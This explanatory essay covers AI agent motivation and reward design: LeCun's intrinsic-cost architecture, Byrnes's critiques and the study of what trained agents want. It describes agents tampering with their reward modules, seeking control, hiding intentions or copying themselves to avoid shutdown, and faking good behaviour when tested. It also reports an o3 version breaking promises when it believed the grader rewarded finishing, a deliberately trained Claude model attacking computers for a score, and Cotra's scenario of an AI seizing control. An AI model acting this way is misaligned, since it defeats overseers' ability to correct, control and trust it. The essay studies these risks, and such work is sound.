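The critic learns by retrieving from memory a past state and the discomfort that the Intrinsic Cost module computed some time later. It then adjusts its prediction to reduce the squared error. Suppose the robot was far from its charger with 30 per cent of its battery left, and its discomfort an hour later was 8. If the critic had predicted 3, the squared error would be (8 − 3)² = 25. Training moves the prediction towards 8, so the next time this happens the robot's discomfort rises while it can still turn back. LeCun compares the built-in scores to pain and the critic's predictions to fear,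 and concludes that such agents will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. Dawid and LeCun add that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

LeCun regards the world model as the main obstacle to progress and has continued to work on it. He and four colleagues designed LeWorldModel to learn from pixels, and *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) cites it.

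### The built-in drives

LeCun suggests many possible drives for the Intrinsic Cost module.

| Drive | What changes the robot's discomfort |
|---|---|
| Pain and fear | Rises with excessive force on the body and with dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity |
| Hunger | Rises when energy reserves are low |
| Thrift | Rises with excessive power consumption |
| Movement | Falls when a legged robot stands up and walks |
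| Curiosity | Falls in new situations |
| Agency | Falls when the robot's actions have a visible effect |
| Company | Falls when the robot is with people, especially if they praise it |
| Empathy | Falls when people nearby are happy and rises when they are in pain |

In the terms used for the parcel robot, the list combines intrinsic costs, such as power consumption, with intrinsic rewards, such as novelty.

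LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside intervention may alter the module. Otherwise, he warns, the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift in a bad direction. For example, if training could change the module to reduce discomfort, the easiest change would be to make it output zero for every state, which would leave the robot with no reason to recharge.

The configurator can still change the weights on the built-in scores to focus the agent on different goals at different times. This weakens the protection, because a drive with a weight of zero has no effect even if the drive itself is unchanged. LeCun recommends only simple adjustments to these weights, because complex ones could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. But he calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to choose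 subgoals.

### Why a hungry robot might seek control

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, published an objection to LeCun's design in 2023. He first considers hunger, pain and curiosity. If a robot is motivated to avoid a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to depend on them less. It could charm them into recharging it or, better still, arrange to recharge itself without asking. People might also hurt the robot or give it too little novelty. In each case, more control over its situation would reduce the discomfort it expects, so control becomes an instrumental goal.

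Byrnes doubts that designers could solve this by removing the three drives. The agent may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals have the same side effect. An agent that wants to design a better solar cell will also do better with more resources and no interruptions.

The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not that it is strong. Suppose staff have a 5 per cent chance each month of forgetting to recharge the robot, which would cause it 40 units of discomfort. Its expected discomfort is 0.05 × 40 = 2 units a month, and stealing a key to the charging room would remove it. The robot takes the key if the module adds 1 unit of discomfort a month for keeping something without permission, but not if it adds 3. As with the agent that bought spare batteries, hunger and pain create only a limited incentive, whereas curiosity is harder to limit in a world that always contains something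 new.

The incentive also depends on how far ahead the robot plans. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead has no incentive to get a key it will need next month. But if having a key has often been followed by a full battery, the critic will learn to predict low discomfort whenever the robot has one. The robot may then seek keys without planning to use them, which turns an instrumental goal into a learned drive.

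This part of the objection still holds as a claim about which way these drives push the robot. Whether it takes the key also depends on what else the module penalises, and so largely on whether the social drives work.

### Scores that the robot can fool

The Intrinsic Cost module could measure a battery with a voltmeter, but no simple instrument can measure whether a person nearby is happy, and LeCun doesn't explain how the module would do it. Byrnes guesses that designers would ask people to watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on several questions, such as whether anyone is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The designers would then train a neural network to predict these ratings, freeze it and put it in the module.

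The robot's kindness would then depend on two learned scores. The frozen network might give wrong scores to scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic might do the same for plans unlike any the robot has tried. Byrnes expects the robot to seek out these errors, because its planner can't distinguish a plan with a mistakenly low discomfort score from a good plan.

Byrnes imagines a robot whose network responds to films of happy people as if the people were there. The robot starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures raise the network's score even more. It now has a reason to stop anyone from turning the films off. In another example, the robot straps people into beds and gives them heroin, and they keep thanking it. The network might give that scene the highest scores for joy, company and praise.

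A more thorough search makes the critic's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a familiar plan will cause 8 units of discomfort, and the critic predicts this correctly. Every unfamiliar plan will cause 10, but the critic's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10 unfamiliar plans, the lowest prediction is about 8.5 on average, so the robot usually chooses the familiar plan. Among 1,000, the lowest is about 6.8 on average, so the robot almost always chooses an unfamiliar plan and ends up worse off. The differentiable design could make such errors easier to find, because LeCun's actor improves a plan with the same kind of calculation that researchers often use to create images that fool a classifier.

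Experience can correct the critic, since the robot later finds out how much discomfort a plan really caused, but the correction comes too late if the plan can't be undone. The frozen network can't learn from its mistakes this way. LeCun's ban on outside changes protects the module from tampering, but it would also stop the designers from fixing a mistake they had found.

Byrnes's second step is therefore a serious problem for any social drive that relies on a learned score. It doesn't establish how a robot with such a drive would behave, because that depends on how large the score's errors are and how widely the robot can search. Byrnes thinks the robot would probably end up with strange motives and no real concern for people, but neither he nor LeCun reports an experiment with such an agent.

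### Attempts to rescue the design

Roman Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes adding an Altruism Controller to H-JEPA, LeCun's design for the world model. The controller records how much social and self-interested drives usually contribute to each kind of plan. A robot's fine movements normally depend on saving power, while its plans for a whole day should depend mostly on the people around it. Suppose social drives usually account for 70 per cent of a daily plan's score, but only 10 per cent of the score of a plan to spend the day collecting batteries. The controller would detect the difference and make the robot plan again, or have the configurator adjust the actor to produce more considerate plans.

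This could catch the stolen key, but probably not the films. A plan that gets an undeservedly high social score appears unusually considerate, so nothing would trigger the controller to stop it.

Leventov also suggests adding many components to the critic to judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other fields. A bad plan would then pass only if every component wrongly approved it. If each of five components wrongly approves one bad plan in 100 and their errors are independent, all five would approve only one in 10 billion. But components that learn from similar examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the real protection would be weaker. Leventov acknowledges that people disagree about these standards, that a network may not be able to learn them from examples, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could disable any of these safeguards. A commenter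 objected that it would be unclear what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered.

LeCun's own answer relies on guardrails, which are built-in cost terms for dangerous behaviour. He argues that giving an agent an objective is easier and more robust than programming each behaviour, because the agent can adapt when conditions change. Since his agent scores a plan before acting, it can reject a harmful plan without first causing the harm. This is an advantage over the simulated robots that learned from penalties after hitting something.

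Guardrails work best for hazards that sensors can measure, such as an arm moving too fast near a person. They would do little to stop a robot from manipulating its owners, because no simple sensor can detect that. The cost module also adds its scores together, so a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a guardrail. And the fast policy runs without the cost module, so a guardrail can't stop a habitual action as it happens.

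A third reply is that people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, yet many are kind and cooperative. Byrnes agrees that a solution therefore probably exists. But people also have social instincts, and nobody knows exactly what the brain computes to produce them. Treating a robot well wouldn't make up for a lack of these instincts, since a person without them may return kindness only while it is useful. Human kindness may also depend on growing up in a human body among other people, which would be hard to reproduce in a machine.

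LeCun's defenders can fairly say that every part of his paper is only a sketch. Byrnes replies that researchers shouldn't wait until the rest is finished to work out the agent's motives. If they learn to build a capable planner first, they might publish instructions for a callous one before anyone knows how to make it kind. This argument doesn't depend on his predictions about films or heroin, and none of the replies answers it.

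### How an agent's goals can change

LeCun's fixed module is one answer to the broader problem that learning can change what an agent pursues. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of change and argues that the remedies conflict.

| Change | Example | Possible remedy | What the remedy makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | People come to value money for its own sake because it predicts other rewards | Fix the goals permanently | Representation drift |
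| Representation drift | An agent that protects pets decides that cows are pets too | Let many learned associations carry value | Motivation drift and both kinds of hacking |
| Motivation hacking | An agent edits its own reward system | Judge predicted outcomes by fixed, current goals | Speed, and again representation drift |
| Representation hacking | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones | Also define goals so that simulations can't meet them | The difficulty of specifying goals |

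Both kinds of hacking are forms of wireheading, a term Larry Niven coined in a 1969 science-fiction story. He was inspired by experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the pleasure centres of animals' brains.

People who lose their religious faith often go on helping the poor. Herd and colleagues suggest that helping has become rewarding in itself through its long association with the original goal. The same process that lets people's values drift can therefore keep those values stable when their beliefs change, a protection that an agent with permanently fixed goals lacks.

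LeCun's Intrinsic Cost module is vulnerable to representation drift because its input is perception's summary of the world rather than raw sensor data, and perception keeps learning. Suppose the fourth number in that summary indicates how close the robot is to people when the designers install the module, but indicates brightness after further training. A module that rewarded being near people would now reward bright lights, although nobody had changed it. The designers could give the module its own frozen copy of perception, but that copy would never learn to recognise anything new.

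The module protects better against motivation hacking, provided the agent judges its plans by the module as it currently stands. Suppose recharging would lead to a discomfort of 2. The robot could instead edit the module to report 0 and let its battery run down, which the current module would score as 9. If the robot judges both plans by the current module, it compares 2 with 9 and recharges, but if it predicts what the module will report after the edit, it compares 2 with 0 and makes the edit.

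LeCun's planner scores predicted states with the current module, which favours recharging. But his critic learns to predict the module's later scores. If the robot once tampered with the module by accident and low scores followed, the critic could learn to favour tampering. Removing the critic would prevent this, but then the robot would have to simulate every plan far into the future. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which learned predictions guide the agent's thoughts, but any action has to pass a full simulation judged by the agent's current goals. They are not sure this would be fast enough, and they warn that an agent that had already hacked its motivation might still harm people to stop them from interfering.

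*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) also classifies the ways a reinforcement learner's behaviour can depart from its designer's intentions, and offers remedies for each. Herd and colleagues' analysis suggests that designers should test such remedies together, since a fix that works alone may weaken another.

### Rewards from the outside world

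In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, predict that agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Unlike LeCun, they would base rewards on measurements of the outside world, such as profits, exam results or heart rates. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward.

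Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that this proposal has the same weakness as LeCun's. An agent rewarded for steps could force the user to exercise, or take the user's fitness tracker and attach it to a paint shaker to register steps. The user's feedback would normally stop this, but a capable agent could manipulate that feedback too. Adjusting the reward also helps only if at least one available setting is safe.

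The learned critic can cause trouble even when the reward is right. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because they predict a bad outcome, although the drug would be rewarding. Someone already addicted may take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. The learned prediction outweighs the built-in reward and, in the case of the medicine, leads the person to change it. This is wise for the person, but a designer would not want an agent to treat its reward function the same way. Because LeCun's agent relies partly on the critic to plan, an unalterable Intrinsic Cost module would not guarantee control over it.

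Developers currently handle such problems by watching the agent, switching it off if it misbehaves, and changing the reward or the training. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. The approach fails once an agent can predict that its developers will switch it off, because the agent can then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. He thinks such an agent would almost certainly be faking any kindness it showed, unless someone invents a reward that makes it care about people.

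Some readers have questioned whether developers could get that far without solving the problem. An agent that fakes its results isn't very useful, so the pursuit of profit might force developers to learn how to specify rewards properly. Byrnes answers that developers can withhold the reward until they are sure the work is sound. That would teach the agent to do good work, but developers would learn little about its motives from the work itself. His answer is convincing when people can check the results, but weaker for research so advanced that nobody can tell whether it is right. In that case, poor rewards might limit the agent's abilities as well as distort its motives.

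Byrnes distinguishes these agents from today's language models, which learn much of their behaviour by imitating human writing. He considers the language models' apparent kindness some evidence of real good behaviour, but expects that evidence to weaken as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training.

### Designing better reward functions

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for systematic research into which rewards would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. He expects AI research to return to reinforcement learning agents, and says that LeCun, Silver and Sutton expect this too. In the discussion of the paper, the field includes curiosity, reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

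Byrnes's research focuses on human social instincts. He argues that a reward based only on visible behaviour can't teach an agent to be honest, because punishing the lies that people detect also teaches the agent not to get caught. He proposes making the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking. People seem to have rewards of this kind. For example, someone feels pleased when they realise an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment, although nothing around them has changed.

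Curiosity bonuses already depend on what an agent has learned as well as on what it does. A similar reward for kindness would be much harder to build, because designers would have to identify the parts of a neural network that represent another person's feelings and track them as the network learned. The agent would also have an incentive to find thoughts that earned the reward without concern for the person. Byrnes believes he has made some progress but does not claim to have a complete design.

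## Finding out what a trained agent wants by raising the price

Even if someone wrote the reward function Byrnes is looking for, they would still have to check whether it worked. A reward function specifies what is rewarded in training, but the agent may learn to want something else that happened to earn the same reward.

### Why reward may not become the goal

Alexander Turner, whose thesis tested attainable utility preservation, argued in 2022 that reward usually won't be the main goal of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. His argument concerns policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, each setting in the agent's network changes by

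change = step size × return × effect of the setting on the log-probability of the action taken

A high return makes the action more likely in similar situations. The return is used only in this update, so the network can learn from it without receiving it as an input or representing it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as a rule to grab any rubbish in the middle of the robot's view. If the robot later discovered what the button does and pressed it, that would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons, and it would then pick up less rubbish. A robot that wants the rubbish gone therefore has a reason not to press the button.

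Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Training also favours agents that seek anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the only rewarded place is also the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Some proofs show that reinforcement learning arrives at the policy with the highest return, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which would soon destroy a real robot.

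Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake and that some agents might too. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked language models, which are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen their thoughts about reward from the start. His argument also applies less clearly to LeCun's planner, which uses the Intrinsic Cost module every time it compares plans.

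A later account, the behavioral selection model, starts from the fact that training selects motives only through the behaviour they produce, so several motives can fit the same training record. A parcel robot that delivered every parcel by road might want customers to have their parcels, want its delivery counter to rise, want to be the version its developers keep, or just have a habit of following roads. All four motives earn the same reward until something changes, such as a fault that lets the robot raise the counter without delivering a parcel. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from January 2026, argues that reward-seeking and related goals are plausible because they are simple and need no roundabout reasoning.

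The same uncertainty applies to penalties. Kordos and colleagues' four-legged robot learned to trot when its reward included an energy penalty. It may weigh energy against speed, or it may have learned only to trot. If an engineer altered the motors so that trotting used more energy than bounding, a robot that weighed energy against speed might switch gaits, provided it could sense the change. A robot that had learned only to trot would keep trotting. A penalty in the training formula can therefore change an agent's behaviour without making the agent averse to using energy. To find out whether it is averse, someone has to change how much energy the agent's actions use after training and watch what it does.

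### Helping across a widening desert

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, proposed studying moral motives by making an action increasingly demanding. Their example is a charity volunteer who may want to help the community or to impress a date. If the shifts get longer, or the date starts working elsewhere, a volunteer who came for the date should quit sooner than one who came to help.

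Mao and colleagues simulate a world with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but it can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and reach only shrubs, and it succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from them. It can't tell trees from shrubs, so it sometimes reaches for fruit it can't get. They count a helping event when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

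A desert separates the red fruit from the yellow. The tall agent can eat well on the red side, but to help it must cross the desert, where there is nothing to eat. The wider the desert, the longer it goes without food. During training the width was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 squares. The tests used even widths up to 20, so the agents faced widths they had not seen in training.

Each tall agent earned its own fruit reward minus a penalty for getting ahead of its partner:

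reward = own reward − β × max(own recent total − partner's recent total, 0)

A recent total is a running sum of rewards that shrinks by 2.5 per cent at each step before the latest reward is added. If the tall agent's total is 10 and the short agent's is 4, the penalty is 4.5 with β at 0.75 and 1.5 with β at 0.25. The researchers trained one tall agent at each of three β values, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All three had some built-in concern for the other agent, so the experiment had no purely selfish agent for comparison.

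The agent with β at 0.75 consistently helped more than the agent at 0.5 as the desert widened. The agent at 0.25 stopped helping altogether once the desert grew wider. A lasting concern for the partner would produce this order, though with one agent per setting, some of the differences could be due to chance.

The penalty is also an odd form of concern, because the tall agent can reduce it by eating less. A fruit worth 1 adds 1 to the agent's recent total, then 0.975, then about 0.95, and so on, for a sum of 40 over a long episode. While the tall agent stays ahead, eating that fruit adds up to 0.25 × 40 = 10 in penalties even at the lowest β, before discounting. An agent could respond by fasting instead of helping, and counting helping events wouldn't distinguish fasting from selfishness.

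### Why the test needs a neutral act

Some agents keep helping when the cost is high because they barely respond to cost at all. Mao and colleagues therefore also require a measurement of how an agent responds to the cost of a morally neutral act. They count one agent as acting more morally than another if it is less sensitive to the cost of helping and still responds sensibly to the cost of the neutral act.

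By the formula for net motivation, if an act is worth B to an agent and its cost weight is v, the agent should stop when the cost exceeds B ÷ v. One stopping point can't separate B from v, and researchers have the same difficulty with a rat's break point. But if v is the same for helping and for the neutral act, dividing the first stopping point by the second cancels v and gives the value of helping relative to the neutral act.

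| Agent | Value of helping | Value of neutral act | Cost weight | Stops helping at | Stops neutral act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about its partner | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Hardly minds effort | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 25 |
| Ignores cost | 2 | 5 | 0 | Never | Never |

The first two agents seem equally kind if we look only at helping, and the third seems kinder than either. Comparing helping with the neutral act shows that the second agent values helping less than half as much as an unimportant errand. We can't make this comparison for the third agent, because it has no stopping point from which to calculate a ratio.

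Mao and colleagues proposed the neutral comparison but didn't run it, and they write that they "cannot conclude anything yet" about their agents' moral cognition. The agents might just be inflexible. Removing the short agent would make everything the tall agent did morally neutral, but the researchers doubt that these agents would notice and act accordingly.

Even a completed comparison would measure only how much an agent values the act, not why. A volunteer who is interested enough in the date will also work long shifts. To tell the reasons apart, the tester has to remove the date as well as lengthen the shifts.

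### Language models that rate their own motivation

Researchers can also ask a language model how motivated it is. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave 1,305 tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All five models were already old when the study appeared in March 2026. Before each task, the model rated its motivation from 1 to 100. The models tended to rate coding tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low. When the researchers asked again, the models gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.88.

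The models then did the tasks, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The models' ratings correlated with judged performance at 0.33 to 0.41 and with response length at 0.18 to 0.30. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings shared 11 to 17 per cent of their variation with performance and 3 to 9 per cent with length. The highest correlations come from ratings that the models gave after the task, with their own answers in view. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, so it also graded its own answers.

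Ability may explain part of the link. The tasks included physical actions no language model can perform and requests a model should refuse. A model that rates these tasks low and then fails to complete them adds to the correlation, whether or not it put in less effort. The models' confidence in their ability to do a task correlated at 0.78 with their overall motivation.

In another test, the researchers asked the models to choose one of two tasks and do it. On average, the models had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other, although they had given the ratings in separate sessions. The researchers stopped each response after the choice, but the models didn't know this would happen.

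Nahum and colleagues also varied how they presented the tasks. When they promised $1,000 for one of the two, the models chose it 81 per cent of the time. When they instead described one task as probably too difficult, with effort making no real difference, the models chose it 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when neither task had a special description. Here are the effects of the futility message on four of the models. The self-ratings, grades and lengths come from tasks the models received one at a time.

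| Model | Self-rating without and with the message | Grade out of 7 | Average tokens | Chose the "futile" task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82, 86 | 5.77, 5.52 | 512, 482 | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81, 78 | 5.65, 5.38 | 504, 431 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68, 39 | 5.28, 4.94 | 527, 434 | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81, 81 | 5.11, 4.84 | 452, 388 | 21.0% |

All four wrote less and did worse. But the promise of $1,000 raised GPT-4o's rating of its own motivation from 82 to 92, while its grade fell to 5.48. Mistral's rating hardly moved. For these models, a change in self-rated motivation is a poor guide to a change in effort.

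People also stop trying when they think success is impossible, as Brehm's theory predicts. The resemblance is weak evidence of a similar motive, because the message also included the words "no point in trying hard", and a model that was only following instructions would write a shorter answer too.

Imitation could account for much of the rest. Human writing is full of people who complain about tedious jobs and do them carelessly, and a model trained to continue such text could reproduce both the complaint and the careless work. The ratings and the behaviour would then agree even if the model had no motive. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the motivation that 162 survey participants expected of a typical human. The models even gave high ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter. Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had motivation, and make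 no claim about internal states. This as-if motivation can still help a developer predict which jobs a model will do badly.

### Prices for newer models

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and then had to do its choice. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting up to 160 temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing joke meanings for acronyms. The creative tasks served much the same purpose as Mao and colleagues' neutral act, because a model that simply preferred short answers would choose the shorter version of creative tasks as well as tedious ones.

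When tasks were equally long, models chose the shorter version of a task more often if it was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the gap was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering. Among the nine that didn't reason, it was 0.58, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues point out that developers have good reason to train models to do tedious work, so the aversion is not obviously a product of training. If they are right, an agent can acquire an aversion that wasn't part of its reward. However, temperature conversions have right answers, unlike jokes, so a model that had learned to avoid mistakes might choose the shorter list because it offers fewer chances to make one.

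Other experiments put an explicit price on what a model prefers. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude models could visit rooms with different content. When the room with the favourite content cost ten times as many coins as the room with the least liked, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the favourite 28 per cent of the time instead of 55, and Claude Opus 4 chose it 36 per cent of the time instead of 42. The paper concedes that the models may simply have been comparing coin amounts. Wording can also make results hard to interpret. In games discussed in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a move would supposedly cause the model pain, and some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely".

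If a model really wants something, it should do better work when offered it as a reward. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as incentives in this way and found no reliable effect.

### When the agent recognises the test

If an agent knows it is being tested and passing is worth T to it, it keeps helping until the cost exceeds (B + T) ÷ v. Suppose helping is worth B = 2, passing is worth T = 18, the neutral act is worth 5 and the cost weight is v = 1. The agent then helps up to a cost of 20 but gives up the neutral act at 5, a ratio of 4, which is twice that of the agent in the table that really cared. Comparing helping with a neutral act therefore exposes an agent that ignores costs, but it makes an agent that is faking look better.

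Raising the cost of helping is useful only if the cost can exceed what passing the test is worth to the agent, and an agent that expects to gain a lot from its testers' trust will keep helping even at a high cost. Stopping early is more informative than continuing. If the agent stops helping at a cost of 3, then B + T is about 3, so helping can't be worth more than about 3 to the agent unless it has a reason to look worse than it is.

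Wang and colleagues consider their own results less vulnerable, because the models had to do the work they chose and most of the choices had no obvious right answer. The second reason is stronger, because having to do the work is a drawback only if the model minds doing it, and the experiment was meant to find out whether it does.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can work out what simpler tests are meant to measure. When a prompt set the preferences of a grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, against those of users, one model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed a model's beliefs rather than the prompt. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, using a different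 set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. A model that follows its developers and one that follows its grader behave alike when developers and grader favor the same behavior, but this training should shift their behavior in opposite directions.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, broke the promise.

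| Version | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. This supports Turner's later qualification about language models more than his original expectation, but it doesn't show that the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake. A model that sought approval to protect some other goal would act the same way.

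Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The invented documents may also have influenced behaviour in ways unrelated to the grader. Both copies of a model can suspect a test, but they share that suspicion, so the difference in their behaviour mainly reflects the belief that the researchers changed. This method requires retraining the model, whereas anyone who can give an agent a task can raise the price.

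## Satisfying an unwanted drive cheaply

The late version of o3 kept its promises mainly when it believed that graders rewarded honesty. A developer who discovers a drive like this could try to train it away by penalizing the agent whenever it cheats. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra has described how this could backfire. In her scenario, an AI called Alex wants reward and sometimes hides flaws in its work to get it. The developers punish the cheating they catch, so Alex learns to cheat without getting caught, and it eventually seizes control to secure its reward.

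*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposes giving Alex the reward instead. It argues that if an unwanted preference is easy to satisfy, developers should consider satisfying it for as long as they don't catch the agent behaving dangerously, unless this would make the agent much less useful or leave it pursuing something worse. The paper compares such preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger does little harm among people who can get food honestly. A fed person still has the drive, as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals do at their set points, but it no longer affects what they do.

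### Which preferences are cheap

The main candidate for this approach is a desire for a high score, since developers can give an agent full marks using almost no resources. Some agents may want more than marks, such as for training to reinforce their behaviour. Developers could satisfy this desire too by running the training step on an otherwise unused copy of the model, provided the agent doesn't care which copy changes.

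Other preferences take a lot to satisfy, even if they sound modest. For example, an agent may want to shape the models that do a company's most important work, or want a high score only because it leads to power later. Developers also can't reliably satisfy preferences about distant places or the far future, because they don't control what happens there.

At least one dangerous model seems to have had a drive that was easy to satisfy. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, it attacked other organisations' computers to get a good score. But it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself. An agent like this could do great harm to get a score that its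 developers could have given it anyway.

### What changes when the score comes first

Suppose an agent values a full score at 10 and no score at 0. Honest work earns the full score 40 per cent of the time. Tampering with the grader earns it 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the developers catch the agent and give it no score. If we ignore effort and damage, net motivation is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for honest work and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for tampering, so the agent tampers.

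Now suppose the developers grant it 9 in advance. It keeps the 9 unless they catch it tampering, and it gets the remaining 1 if it does the task well. Honest work is then worth 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 9.4. Tampering still leads to 10 or nothing, so it is still worth 8.

| Granted in advance | Honest work | Tampering | Tampering pays if it works more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 40% |
| 9 | 9.4 | 8 | 94% |
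| 10 | 10 | 8 | Never |

Tampering is as likely to work as before and leads to the same full score, but the agent now loses its 9 if it is caught. If it kept the 9 even when caught, tampering would be worth 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 9.8, which is still more than honest work, but by only 0.4 instead of 4. If it kept a 10 whatever it did, both options would be worth 10, and the score would give it no reason to prefer one over the other.

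The agent's choice would then depend on its other motives. Suppose it also gets an intrinsic reward of 1 from honestly trying to help the user. Before the grant, this raises the value of honest work only from 4 to 5, which is still less than the value of tampering. Once the agent gets 10 unconditionally, the extra 1 is enough to make it choose honest work, even though it cares no more about the user than before.

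The grant also makes shortcuts that nobody would catch, such as glossing over a gap in an argument, less attractive, because only a tenth of the reward now depends on the outcome. If such a shortcut always earns full marks, it is worth 10 without the grant, while honest work is worth 5, including the reward for helping. With 9 granted in advance, the shortcut is still worth 10, but honest work is worth 10.4.

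Redwood Research is most interested in work that people can't check, such as research on how to make more advanced AI systems safe. It points out that a hungry dog may obey a trainer who controls the food, but is less likely to obey when out of the trainer's sight or near spilled food. For hard-to-check research, Redwood Research would consider dropping the bonus for good results altogether, so that the agent needn't think about what a grader would like. It also expects that a satisfied agent would be harder for outsiders to bribe, and that agents would be more willing to admit to unwanted preferences if they were rewarded for it.

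### Finding the right payment

A developer can't look up how much an agent values a score, so Redwood Research suggests measuring it by offering the agent a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99 per cent chance of its favourite outcome among those the developers can easily provide. If the agent loses the gamble, it gets something neutral, such as the average reward from recent training. The developers adjust the guaranteed reward until the agent has no preference between the two options. If the best outcome is worth 10 to the agent and the neutral one 0, the right guaranteed reward is worth 9.9. An agent that gets this reward for cooperating should refuse any scheme with less than a 99 per cent chance of success, provided it has no other reason to rebel.

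The developers would repeat the experiment on different kinds of task, since an agent may want different things when writing code and when chatting. They would also have to give the agent whatever they offered, which rules out honest experiments on some preferences. If a model wants its developers to store it permanently, they can't store it in one trial and delete it in the next, so they would have to rely on asking the model.

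How an agent responds to a lottery with known odds may also be a poor guide to how it treats its own plans. An agent that turns down a lottery with a 95 per cent chance of winning could still attempt a break-in with a 50 per cent chance of success if it wrongly believed that the plan couldn't fail.

Redwood Research tried a simple version twice on Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the proposal. The model had to explain how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution. It could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial it chose the donation but denied having hidden preferences of this kind. In the other it declined to choose. A summary of its reasoning included the remark that it was not "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", and Redwood Research suspected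 that the model considered such a preference shameful. The model may instead have been telling the truth, and two conversations are too few to determine which explanation is right. In the trial where it chose the donation, the alternative prize was also limited to $50, so the donation was the better offer regardless of any hidden preference.

### Would a satisfied agent still try?

A satisfied agent may stop making an effort. Suppose success is worth 10 points, and careful work raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent but subtracts 0.5 points for effort. Care then adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to the expected score, which is more than the effort subtracts. If the agent is granted 9 of the 10 points in advance, care adds only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points, so the agent works carelessly.

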